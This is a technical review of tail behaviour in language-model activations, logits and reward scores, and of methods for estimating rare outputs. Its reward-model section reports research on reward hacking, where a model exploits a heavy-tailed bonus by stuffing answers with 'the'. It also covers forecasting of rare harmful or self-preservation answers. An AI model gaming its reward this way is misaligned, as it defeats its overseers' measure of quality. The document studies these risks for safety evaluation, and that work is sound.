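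Jaini and colleagues got around the restriction by starting with heavy-tailed noise. *Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (2024) instead uses transformations that are not Lipschitz. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) keeps the network Lipschitz and transforms the data outside it. The method replaces each data value x with sign(x) log(1 + |x|) before training, which turns a Pareto tail into an exponential one, and reverses the change after generation. The reversal is exponential for large values, so the final output can be heavy-tailed even though the network's output is not. None of the paper's 2,880 benchmark runs of the method diverged severely.

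### When the slope bound is useless

The bound on P(f(z) > E[f(z)] + t) is below 10^-9 only when t exceeds about 6.4K, so it is informative only if K is not much larger than the outputs that matter. The usual way to bound K is to multiply the bounds for successive layers. For a hundred layers that can each double the difference between two inputs, this gives K = 2^100, or about 10^30, even if the whole network never increases a difference by nearly that much. Finding the smallest valid K is computationally hard.

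In an extreme example, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, while limiting the size of the weights (*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*). They also had to change self-attention, the component that combines information from different tokens, because its standard form has no global slope bound. A model with 145 million parameters and a slope bound below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, but the matching model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160.

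Even the exact constant would not determine how the tail behaves at a particular probability. Let f(z) = exp(z) for z up to 7 and stay constant after that. Neither its slope nor its value exceeds about 1,100, so with Gaussian input the output is light-tailed. But the sum of two independent outputs exceeds 450 exactly when the sum of the corresponding lognormals does, with a probability of about one in a billion, because the cap changes only values above about 1,100 and leaves them above 450. At that threshold, a single big jump still causes the event nearly every time.

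### Why every logit is light-tailed

The architecture of a language model bounds its logits. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes the final layers of virtually all current models. Root-mean-square normalisation, the simpler of the two usual types, divides the last activation vector x by the square root of its mean square. If x has n entries, the result x̂ has length √n, or slightly less because of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The model then rescales each entry by a learned factor, may add a learned constant, and takes the inner product of the result with a vector w_i for each possible next token i.

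The normalised vectors lie on a sphere, so the vectors of logits lie on an ellipsoid. Finlayson and colleagues use its shape to identify which model produced an output. For tail probabilities, the important point is that an ellipsoid is bounded. If v_i is w_i with each entry multiplied by the learned factor, and b_i is the contribution of the learned constant, then

|logit i| ≤ √n ‖v_i‖ + |b_i|.

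A bounded variable has a finite E[exp(θX)] for every θ, so every logit is light-tailed, whatever the distribution of prompts.

Activations in earlier layers do not have this bound, but they are still bounded because the model has finitely many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible inputs, so each activation has a largest value. This argument does not require a slope bound, and it also applies to self-attention.

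Neither bound does much to constrain probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. Suppose n = 4,096, b_i = 0, and the direction of x̂ is uniformly random. The logit then has standard deviation ‖v_i‖, and the bound lies 64 standard deviations above the mean. At 6 standard deviations, the tail probability is within 10% of the Gaussian value, so the bound has almost no effect. The directions of real activations are not uniformly random. If there are a few preferred directions, the logit could have a lognormal or Pareto tail throughout this probability range and still never exceed the bound.

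### A local test for heavy and light tails

Every logit has the same limiting class, so a useful distinction between logits has to be made over a specific range of probabilities. One option is to measure how the tail bends in that range by taking the thresholds with tail probabilities 10^-5, 10^-7 and 10^-9 and dividing the gap between the second and third by the gap between the first and second. This ratio is 1 for an exponential variable.

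| Distribution | Second gap / first gap |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 |
| Lognormal, log-variance 0.01 | 0.93 |
| Exponential | 1 |
| Lognormal, log-variance 1 | 2.0 |
| Pareto, tail 1/(1 + x) | 100 |

The lognormal with log-variance 0.01 is heavy-tailed in the limit but behaves like a light-tailed variable over this range. The capped lognormal with the cutoff at z = 7 is bounded, but it looks heavy-tailed here, with a ratio of 2.0, because the cap lies beyond all three thresholds.

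The bend matters for extrapolating from common values to rare ones, but the choice of sampling method depends more on whether the event comes from one large component or many moderate ones. Asmussen and Lehtomaa (2017), in *Distinguishing Log-Concavity from Heavy Tails*, propose a benchmark based on this contrast for sums of two variables. They note that well-behaved densities usually have a convex logarithm if they are heavy-tailed and a concave one if they are light-tailed. If two independent variables with density f sum to u, the likelihood of a split into x and u - x is proportional to f(x) f(u - x). Among splits near x = u/2, the equal split is the most likely if ln f is concave there and the least likely if it is convex.

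The relevant part of the density is the part near the values that the components would take. The logarithm of a lognormal density with log-variance σ² is concave up to x = exp(1 - σ²) and convex beyond. For σ² = 0.1, the change comes at 2.46. The sum of ten such lognormals from the earlier table reaches its threshold of 16 when each is about 1.6, well inside the concave region. This agrees with the finding that the sum becomes large through many moderate contributions.

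One can write a network's score as a sum of n components and compare each with its usual mean. When the score exceeds u, the test statistic is the largest excess of any component over its mean, divided by the total excess. The event is locally heavy if this share is close to 1 and locally light if the excess is spread over many components. The result may be mixed near the transition between regimes that Berger and colleagues describe.

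The test depends on the choice of components. If X1 and X2 are independent standard normals, a large value of X1 + X2 usually comes from both. But (X1 + X2)/√2 is also a standard normal, and in coordinates that use it as a component, the same event comes from that component alone. A fair comparison therefore needs components that reflect how the randomness enters, such as separately sampled parts of a prompt. The test also needs examples of the event, which are hard to obtain when its probability is 10^-9. In practice one would measure the share at several lower thresholds u and check whether it rises with u.

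The bend can indicate a heavy tail when the share does not. In the random network with depth/width = 0.1, the tail bends like a heavy one, and a unit exceeds 6 standard deviations about 70,000 times as often as a Gaussian variable would. When a unit does exceed that level, the overall size of the activations is typically about 2.7 times its median. In a network with 100 layers, each layer needs to contribute only about 1% extra growth to reach that size, so no single layer makes a big jump.

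The reverse can happen in a trained model. Suppose a logit is standard normal over most prompts, but one prompt in a million contains a phrase that raises the logit by 10. The logit then exceeds 6 with probability about 10^-6, a thousand times the Gaussian value, and the phrase causes 999 of every 1,000 of these exceedances. A sample of 100,000 prompts will usually not contain the phrase, so every plot of the tail will look Gaussian.

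## Measured tails of activations, logits and model scores, 2022 to 2026

The theoretical bounds leave the tail of a trained network almost unconstrained between probabilities of 10^-5 and 10^-9, so researchers have to measure its shape there. They have measured hidden activations, logits, reward-model scores and the probabilities of harmful answers, but their samples rarely reach probabilities below 10^-5. Several well-known "heavy tails" also describe differences between coordinates rather than how one coordinate varies from prompt to prompt.

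### Three measuring tools and their traps

The Hill estimator measures the tail index α. Sort the sample so that X(1) is the largest value, choose a number k, and compute

1/α = (1/k) [ln(X(1)/X(k+1)) + ... + ln(X(k)/X(k+1))].

In an exact power law, the logarithm of the ratio of a value to the threshold it exceeds is exponentially distributed with mean 1/α. The average of these logarithms estimates 1/α, and the resulting estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√k. But the formula gives a positive index for positive values from any distribution. The table shows the index it gives, with unlimited data, for two distributions that are not power laws.

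| Share of values used | Standard normal | Standard lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 7.7 | 2.95 |
| Top 0.1% | 12 | 3.6 |
| Top 0.01% | 16 | 4.2 |
| Top 0.001% | 21 | 4.7 |

A Hill index that keeps rising as the cut-off moves outwards suggests that the tail is not a power law, so a single index is hard to interpret without its cut-off. The index also depends on where zero lies, so adding 1 to every normal value raises the second entry from 12 to about 16 without changing the tail's shape.

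The generalised Pareto fit describes how far values exceed a high threshold t:

P(X > t + y | X > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(-1/ξ).

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the usual interpretation of the shape parameter ξ. A positive ξ means a power law with α = 1/ξ, zero means an exponential tail, and a negative ξ means the variable has a maximum. This classification differs from the division into heavy and light tails, since the lognormal is heavy-tailed but its shape parameter tends to zero, as the normal's does. The lognormal's local value falls slowly, from about 0.25 at the top 1% to 0.14 at a tail probability of 10^-9.

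Normal data have the opposite problem, because their local shape is slightly negative and the fitted distribution therefore has a maximum that the normal distribution lacks. Matching the formula to the exact mean and variance of a normal variable's top 1% gives ξ = -0.093 and a maximum of 6.32. The fitted probability is only 23% too low at the threshold whose true probability is 10^-5, but about 60,000 times too low at the threshold for 10^-9. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* proposes that evaluators check the goodness of fit, the stability of ξ across thresholds and the effect size before interpreting an estimate.

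A negative shape parameter ξ implies a finite maximum, which some scores do have. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) fitted ξ = -0.39 to the largest cosine similarities between the outputs of a trained encoder, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. But they caution that a bounded score need not have a negative shape parameter, and that a finite batch cannot identify the limiting class with certainty.

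Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal variable, and some authors subtract this 3 from the values they report. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports 3.66 and 3.94 for GPT-2 neurons on two datasets. These neurons are close to normal if the values are raw, but have a higher kurtosis than a Laplace (two-sided exponential) variable if 3 has already been subtracted.

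Neither reading is very informative about rare events. In the earlier example, one prompt in a million raises a normal logit by 10. The logit's kurtosis is only 3.01, yet the logit exceeds 6 a thousand times as often as a normal variable would.

### What 5,000 samples can show

A small sample cannot distinguish a lognormal tail from a power law. For example, the standard lognormal exceeds 10.24 with probability 1%. A second distribution could be identical up to 10.24 but follow a power law beyond it with index 2.95, the value the Hill formula gives for the lognormal's own top 1%.

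A sample of 5,000 contains about 50 values above 10.24. With that sample, even the best possible test, with both distributions known exactly, would identify the right one only about 63% of the time. Being right 95% of the time would take a sample of about 130,000. Yet the probability of exceeding 403 is 10^-9 under the lognormal and 2 × 10^-7 under the other distribution.

The sample contains no direct evidence about either number. The largest of 5,000 values is typically about a one-in-5,000 event, which is 200,000 times more common than a one-in-a-billion event. An estimate at 10^-9 therefore depends almost entirely on the curve the analyst chose. Even an analyst who is sure that the tail follows a power law has only 50 values to fit. Changing the index by one standard error in either direction gives estimates at 403 ranging from about 4 × 10^-8 to 9 × 10^-7.

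### Coordinates that are always large

Researchers found the best-known extreme activations while working on quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found in *LLM.int8()* that a few coordinates of the hidden vectors in large language models have values up to 20 times as large as the rest. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of text contained about 150,000 such outliers, all in six coordinates.

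Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations are far larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. These massive activations occur in fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token and a few delimiters such as full stops, and their values hardly change with the input. Setting them to zero ruins the model's performance, but replacing them with their average values makes almost no difference.

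To have a heavy tail over prompts, a coordinate must usually take ordinary values and occasionally very large ones. A coordinate with nearly the same huge value on every prompt does not have a heavy tail, because its distribution is a narrow spike far from zero.

Statistics that pool all coordinates can't distinguish heavy tails within coordinates from differences in scale between them. Suppose a hidden vector has 4,096 Gaussian coordinates, six of which have a standard deviation 20 times that of the others. The pooled kurtosis is 281, although no coordinate has a heavy tail. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) reports that kurtosis reaches 271 by layer 11 and interprets this as a sign of extremely heavy tails. It also reports that the top 1% of channels hold 55% of the activations' total squared size in that layer, and attributes quantisation failures mainly to these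 dominant channels. A fixed difference in scale between channels could produce both figures.

*Softpick* (2025) shows that pooled kurtosis can depend strongly on the architecture. The paper replaces softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, with a variant that can assign a weight of exactly zero. In a model with 340 million parameters, this reduced the kurtosis of all hidden activations on ten texts from 33,510 to 340 and removed the massive activations from every layer except the last. If a fraction q of the entries are equally massive and dominate the variance, the kurtosis is about 1/q, so the original figure could come from one massive entry in every 33,500.

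### Neurons and pre-activations in trained networks

Measurements of individual neurons over many inputs are closer to what rare-event estimation needs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) plots the activations of one neuron from layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model. They peak sharply at zero, and a mixture of Laplace distributions fits them better than a Gaussian does. A Laplace tail is exponential, which puts it at the border of the light-tailed class, although the paper calls the tails heavy.

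A plausible explanation is that the neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the same input, one of which has first passed through an activation function that acts as a gate. The product of two independent normal variables has an exponential tail, as in the two-layer case of the random-weight theorems. The neuron's large activations fit this account, since they occur when the gate is positive and are as often positive as negative.

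In *IGLU*, Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto (2026) applied the Hill estimator to pre-activations, the values that enter a network's activation functions. They measured three trained networks that used the paper's new activation function: ResNet-20, a convolutional image classifier; ViT-Tiny, a transformer for images; and GPT-2 Small, a language model.

| Network | Normalisation | Hill index α |
|---|---|---|
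| ResNet-20 | batch | 10.4 |
| ResNet-20 | none | 11.28 |
| GPT-2 Small | layer | 20.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | layer | 23.2 |
| GPT-2 Small and ViT-Tiny | none | training diverged |

If the tails are exact power laws, an index of 10.4 means that doubling a high threshold divides the probability of exceeding it by about 1,350, and an index of 20.7 means that doubling it divides the probability by about 1.7 million. Both tails are much lighter than those of Pareto variables with α below 2, for which tilting clearly fails.

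Exactly normal data would give every index in the table at some cut-off, from the top 0.24% for 10.4 to about the top three in a million for 23.2, so the indices are not evidence of power laws either. Kang and colleagues report no cut-off, sample size or error bars. If they used the same cut-off throughout, the ordering would still suggest that the ResNet has the heavier tail. If that cut-off was the top 1%, however, the transformer values would indicate tails lighter than a Gaussian's.

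They attribute the transformers' lighter tails to layer normalisation, but could not test this because both transformers failed to train without it. Removing batch normalisation from the ResNet shifted the index only slightly, towards a lighter tail.

### Logits within a single context

Most published logit measurements fix the prompt and compare the scores of all possible next tokens. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the scores in each context and found that the logit of rank r is close to

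μ - s ln r,

where μ and the slope s depend on the context. The number of tokens with logits above x therefore falls like exp(-x/s), which is an exponential tail. The average slope was between 1.41 and 1.70 in ten models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. At a slope of 1.5, raising the threshold by about 3.5 reduces the number of tokens above it by a factor of ten.

The straight line alone is weak evidence for an exponential tail. Over the 2,000 highest logits, it explained about 99% of the variance in the models' scores, but it explained as much for sorted Gaussian samples and 92% for lognormal ones. Narashiman and colleagues therefore relied more on the slope. Over the top 500 logits, the slope in two Pythia models rose from about 0.2 before training to about 1.6 afterwards.

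In *Out-of-Vocabulary Sampling Boosts Speculative Decoding*, Timor, Mamou and colleagues (2025) described similar data differently. They found that a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with index 5, fit GPT-2's logits for one random prompt better than a normal distribution did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because their fits cover different parts of the distribution and a vocabulary is too small to reveal the limiting tail. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so even its highest logit corresponds to a tail probability of only about 2 × 10^-5.

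Rare-event estimation depends on the distribution of a fixed token's logit over prompts, which differs from the distribution of scores within one context. A token's logit could have a Gaussian tail over prompts even if the scores within each context had an exponential tail, or the reverse.

Narashiman and colleagues ran each model on about 200,000 contexts, but these were overlapping windows of the same ten books. They also stored the scores in sorted order, without recording which token each score belonged to. Even if they had tracked a single token, 200,000 contexts would be enough to measure probabilities only down to about one in 100,000. No published measurement appears to track a fixed logit over random prompts down to probabilities between 10^-6 and 10^-9, for these models or larger ones.

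### Reward models and the KL penalty

The tail class of a reward model's scores directly affects training. A reward model is a network, usually trained on human preferences, that scores a language model's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts the language model to maximize the average score minus a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an answer. The penalty is meant to keep the language model close to answers that the reward model scores reliably.

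Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty cannot limit the mean reward if the reward is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there are other distributions with arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

The construction moves a small amount of probability far into the tail. Suppose the reward exceeds x with probability (1 + x)^(-2), so its mean is 1. Raising the probability of a reward above one million from 10^-12 to 10^-5 increases the mean by 20, because rewards in that range average two million. The KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.00015 nats.

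With an exponential reward of mean 1, the same gain requires a large KL divergence. The distribution that achieves a given mean with the least KL divergence is an exponential tilt of the original, and tilting to a mean of 21 gives a divergence of 21 - 1 - ln 21, or about 17 nats. A heavy-tailed reward has no such tilt, just as in the simulation problem.

The danger depends on which part of the score has the heavy tail. If the score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, and only the error is heavy-tailed, the model can get a very high score with answers no better than before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected quality grow without bound.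 They doubt that error and quality are independent in practice.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether scores from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. Kwa and colleagues compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and plotted Hill estimates over a range of cut-offs.

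The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on Llama's text were approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier and a Hill estimate of about 0.20 at high values. If that is an estimate of 1/α, it is little evidence of a power law, because the Hill estimate for the top 5% of a standard normal distribution is 0.21.

Samples of this size can measure tail probabilities only down to about 3 × 10^-5, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for high-scoring inputs with an optimiser that changes tokens to raise the reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of -0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about -1,340. A model that gave that sequence in 1% of answers and otherwise answered as Llama does would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, and its average reward would be 0.026 higher. Restricting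 Llama to the best 1.6 in a million of its ordinary answers would produce the same divergence and raise the average reward far more.

The search found no easy way to get a huge score, though a stronger optimiser might find one. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the two models' scores are consistent with light tails, which suggests that their errors are light-tailed too. To show what a heavy tail can do, they also added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus in one training run, based on the number of times an answer used the word "the". The model learned to fill its answers with the word, and the reward passed one billion.

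### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate deliberately. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows a specified bad behaviour. They then use a few hundred prompts to forecast how large p will be for the worst of tens of thousands. Since p cannot exceed 1, they work with the score

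ψ = -ln(-ln p),

which has no upper limit, and assume that its tail over prompts is exponential. The logarithm of P(ψ > x) is then a straight line for large x. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

On the original scale, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides the worst prompt's -ln p by a constant factor. If the worst prompt in a hundred has p = 10^-6 and the worst in a thousand has p = 10^-3, that factor is 2. The forecast is then p = 0.03 for the worst in ten thousand and p = 0.18 for the worst in a hundred thousand.

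Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. They generated 100,000 prompts for each question and used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared these forecasts with those of a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores ψ. The table gives the average error in powers of ten.

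| Forecast quantity | Exponential tail | Normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by an average of more than three powers of ten. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation, where the average error for the highest p was 0.06 powers of ten, against 0.12 for the baseline.

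The comparison does not establish that ψ has an exponential tail, because the two methods differ in the scores they fit as well as in the curve they assume. The baseline fits all the scores, most of which are ordinary, while the main method fits only the top ten. Jones and colleagues note that the maxima of many distributions approach the Gumbel distribution, whose tail is exponential, but the normal distribution is one of these, so extreme value theory does not show that ψ itself has an exponential tail. The straight line may be only a good local approximation to a curved tail.

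A slope estimated from ten scores is also imprecise. For an exactly exponential tail, the best estimate has a standard error of about 32%. In the example above, the straight line implies that p exceeds 0.5 for about one prompt in two million. Changing the slope by one standard error in either direction gives frequencies of about 1.4 × 10^-8 and 3 × 10^-6, which differ by a factor of about 200.

The tests extrapolate by at most three orders of magnitude, and the largest prompt sets contain 100,000 distinct prompts. Jones and colleagues expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but a billion queries is four orders of magnitude more than the largest prompt set they could check.

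The method also needs p for each test prompt, and measuring a small p by repeated sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. More accurate values of p would improve the ten points on the plot, but the forecast would still depend on the tail staying straight beyond them.

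## Rare-output estimators for language models and the tails they assume, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have also built methods that estimate the probability of one particular rare output, instead of extending a curve fitted to the highest scores. Their papers seldom discuss tail classes, but most of the methods are efficient only if the rare event builds up through several moderate contributions, and they would fail if it came from a single big jump.

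### The 2024 benchmark

Wu and Hilton (2024) built the benchmark in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, 512-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each model reads a short random input and outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate the probability, over random inputs, that the model outputs a given target token.

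The eight input distributions include hexadecimal strings, Python tokens and English words. Inputs are 21 to 34 tokens long, and the random tokens are independent. For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token was the model's top output. They then picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5.

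Each method could call the model about 2^16 (65,536) times. With that budget, crude Monte Carlo would sample a target of probability 10^-6 in about one run in 16, and a target of probability 10^-9 in about one run in 15,000.

### Two methods that tilt the inputs

Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) samples whole inputs x with probability proportional to

p(x) exp(M(x)/T),

where p is the original distribution, M(x) is the target's logit and T is a temperature. This is exponential tilting of the logit with θ = 1/T. A Markov chain produces the samples by changing one token at a time, and the gradient of the logit guides its proposals.

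Independent token gradient importance sampling (ITGIS) tilts the distribution at each token position separately. It uses the average gradient to estimate how much each possible token adds to the target's logit. It therefore accounts for tokens that raise the logit on their own, but not for effects that depend on a combination, such as two matching tokens.

Both tilts always exist because every logit is bounded, but their efficiency depends on how the logit becomes large. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million phrase raises a standard normal logit by 10. With T = 1, tilting makes the phrase about 22,000 times more common relative to other prompts, so it appears in 2% of tilted samples. Independent samples from this tilt would estimate the chance of exceeding 6 with a relative variance of about 130, compared with a million for crude Monte Carlo. Tilting can therefore handle a jump of one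 fixed size, unlike a Pareto jump, which can be arbitrarily large.

However, the temperature has to suit the jump. At T = 2.24, the value Wu and Hilton selected by tuning for MHIS on the Spanish inputs, the phrase would appear in only about one in 11,500 samples. The Markov chain also has to find the phrase, and if the phrase consists of three tokens that raise the logit only when all are present, a chain that changes one token at a time gets no guidance towards it.

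### Two methods that extrapolate activations

Gaussian logit difference (GLD) treats the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit as normally distributed, and estimates the gap's mean and standard deviation from ordinary samples. Wu and Hilton intended it as a simple baseline.

Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) assumes no particular curve:

1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activation vector from which the model computes its logits.
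2. Whiten these vectors, which means applying a linear map that makes the coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which the target wins. Split every activation into a component a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b and record the share of the n² combinations for which the target wins.

The 65,536 samples yield 4.3 billion combinations of a and b, enough in principle to detect a probability of 10^-9. Sorting the values of a avoids checking the combinations one by one. Combining the values this way is valid only if a and b are independent, and whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated.

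### The average losses

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by the Itakura–Saito loss, p/q - ln(p/q) - 1. The loss is about 1.5 for an estimator that is always 11 times too high or always about 4 times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions. Its first row uses the best constant estimate to represent crude Monte Carlo.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
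|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

ITGIS performs best on the smallest model and MHIS on the other two. Wu and Hilton attribute this to interactions between tokens, which matter more in larger models.

These losses are weak evidence about tails, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. An estimate of zero has infinite loss, so they replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b. They fitted a, b and c separately for each method and input distribution to minimise the loss, using cross-validation to limit overfitting. The exponent c stretches or shrinks all the estimates on a logarithmic scale, so it can largely hide a tail that is consistently too heavy or too light.

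GLD has a similar adjustment but hardly improves on a constant. If the gap were Gaussian for every target, its mean and standard deviation would determine the probability, and GLD would be nearly exact. So the gaps are not Gaussian out to these probabilities, but their tails could be either heavier or lighter than Gaussian tails.

### How many samples QLD needs

Wu and Hilton work out QLD's sample requirement for an idealised case in which a and b are independent standard normals. Suppose the target wins when αa + βb > t, with α² + β² = 1, so that p is roughly exp(-t²/2). The largest of n normal draws is about √(2 ln n), so the largest combination is about (α + β)√(2 ln n). It reaches t when

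n ≈ p^(-1/(α+β)²).

If a and b have equal weight, QLD needs p^(-1/2) samples, or about 32,000 for a probability of 10^-9. If b has twice the weight of a, it needs p^(-5/9), or 100,000, which exceeds the budget. If only a matters, it needs 1/p and has no advantage over crude Monte Carlo.

Getting an accurate estimate takes many more samples than getting a positive one. For an even split and p = 10^-9, the relative variance is about 794,000/n + 10^9/n². With 65,536 samples, the standard deviation is 3.5 times the probability. Reducing it to 10% of the probability takes about 80 million samples, compared with 100 billion for crude Monte Carlo.

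Wu and Hilton do not consider heavy tails in this calculation, but their effect follows from the principle of a single big jump. Let a and b be independent, each with tail 1/(1 + x), and let the event be a + b > u, where u is two billion and the event's probability p is about 10^-9. The largest of 65,536 such draws is typically around 100,000, so no sum of two draws comes near u. A positive estimate requires a sample in which a or b is about as large as u, and finding one takes about 1/p samples.

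With the benchmark's budget, QLD would return zero in more than 99.99% of runs. In a run that contained a jump above u, nearly all of the jump's 65,536 partners would produce the event, so the estimate would be about 1/65,536, or 15,000 times too high. The relative variance is about 1/(np), the same as for crude Monte Carlo.

Lognormal components are only slightly better. For two standard lognormals and a probability of 10^-9, the threshold is 450, and n must be about 33 million, some 500 times the budget, before the largest a and the largest b add up to it.

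When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its performance improved and then levelled off below that of the tilting methods. They attribute this to the independence assumption, since the error from an uneven split should disappear with enough samples. That inference is reasonable for Gaussian components, but with a heavy-tailed component the rarest targets could need a billion samples, and performance could seem to level off long before that.

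### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested another method on the same benchmark in July 2026. It adapts multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a sequence of more common ones:

1. Start with 2,000 whitened activations from ordinary inputs.
2. Score each by the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
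3. Set a level that 40% of the activations reach. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy through 900 steps of a Markov chain that stays above the level and otherwise follows an assumed distribution of activations, called the prior.
5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, where the target wins, and multiply the surviving shares together.

Estimating a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. Since the chain moves the activations well beyond any that the model produced, the prior determines the shape of the tail. Parulekar and Liu chose an independent Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom for each whitened coordinate. In their tuning runs, the median loss with a Gaussian prior was about five times as high.

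They also corrected an error in the published QLD code that made it reject valid candidates when searching for the shortest winning vector. Wu and Hilton had noticed small bugs in the same routine but did not expect them to affect the results. With the correction, QLD performs better than it did in 2024.

Parulekar and Liu scored the methods without adjusting the estimates first. They designed a family of losses that stay finite when an estimate is zero, with a parameter that sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. One setting penalizes overestimates and underestimates by the same factor about equally, and another approximates the Itakura–Saito loss. The table gives the average losses for both settings.

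| Method | Symmetric: 1, 2, 4 layers | Underestimates cost more: 1, 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD, corrected | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,020, 857 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Splitting does best under the symmetric loss, though the result is nearly a tie on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets, so it does best under the loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily. ITGIS and MHIS, which did best in 2024, come last under both losses because they often return zero.

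Every method has large errors. Under the symmetric loss, a score of 17 is equivalent to being wrong by a factor of about 110 on every target, and a score of 67 is equivalent to a factor of about 1,300. Errors this large did not show under the 2024 adjustment.

Splitting takes about 400 seconds per target on the two-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD. Splitting's advantage is greatest for the rarest targets. For targets with probabilities above about 5 × 10^-7, QLD has the lower symmetric loss on the two-layer and four-layer models.

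QLD's consistent overestimates suggest that a and b are dependent, with the combinations that produce the target occurring less often in real activations than in the recombined ones. Parulekar and Liu propose heavy-tailed activations as a possible cause, but if a and b were independent, QLD would be unbiased whatever their tails, and heavy tails would usually make it return zero. The outliers they cite from Dettmers, Sun and their colleagues don't contradict this, because whitening removes differences in scale between coordinates.

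### The prior-tail experiment

Parulekar and Liu then varied the number of degrees of freedom in the prior, where fewer degrees mean a heavier tail. They used the two-layer model and three of the input distributions, with 12 targets per distribution and one run per target. They counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. The table shows the results for the hexadecimal inputs, the hardest case, along with the standard deviation of a t-variable with scale 1.

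| Degrees of freedom | Severe underestimates | Standard deviation at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 1.73 |
| 5 | 8% | 1.29 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.12 |
| Infinite (Gaussian) | 92% | 1.00 |

The change from 8% to 92%, or from 1 target in 12 to 11, is too large to be chance. The prior made little difference for the other two input distributions, Python tokens ending in a colon and English words.

The experiment suggests that a Gaussian prior is too narrow for the hexadecimal inputs, but it doesn't necessarily show that the activations have heavy tails. The published algorithm gives every coordinate a t-distribution with scale 1, although whitened coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. If the experiment kept this scale, lowering the degrees of freedom widened the whole distribution, not just its tails, as the last column shows.

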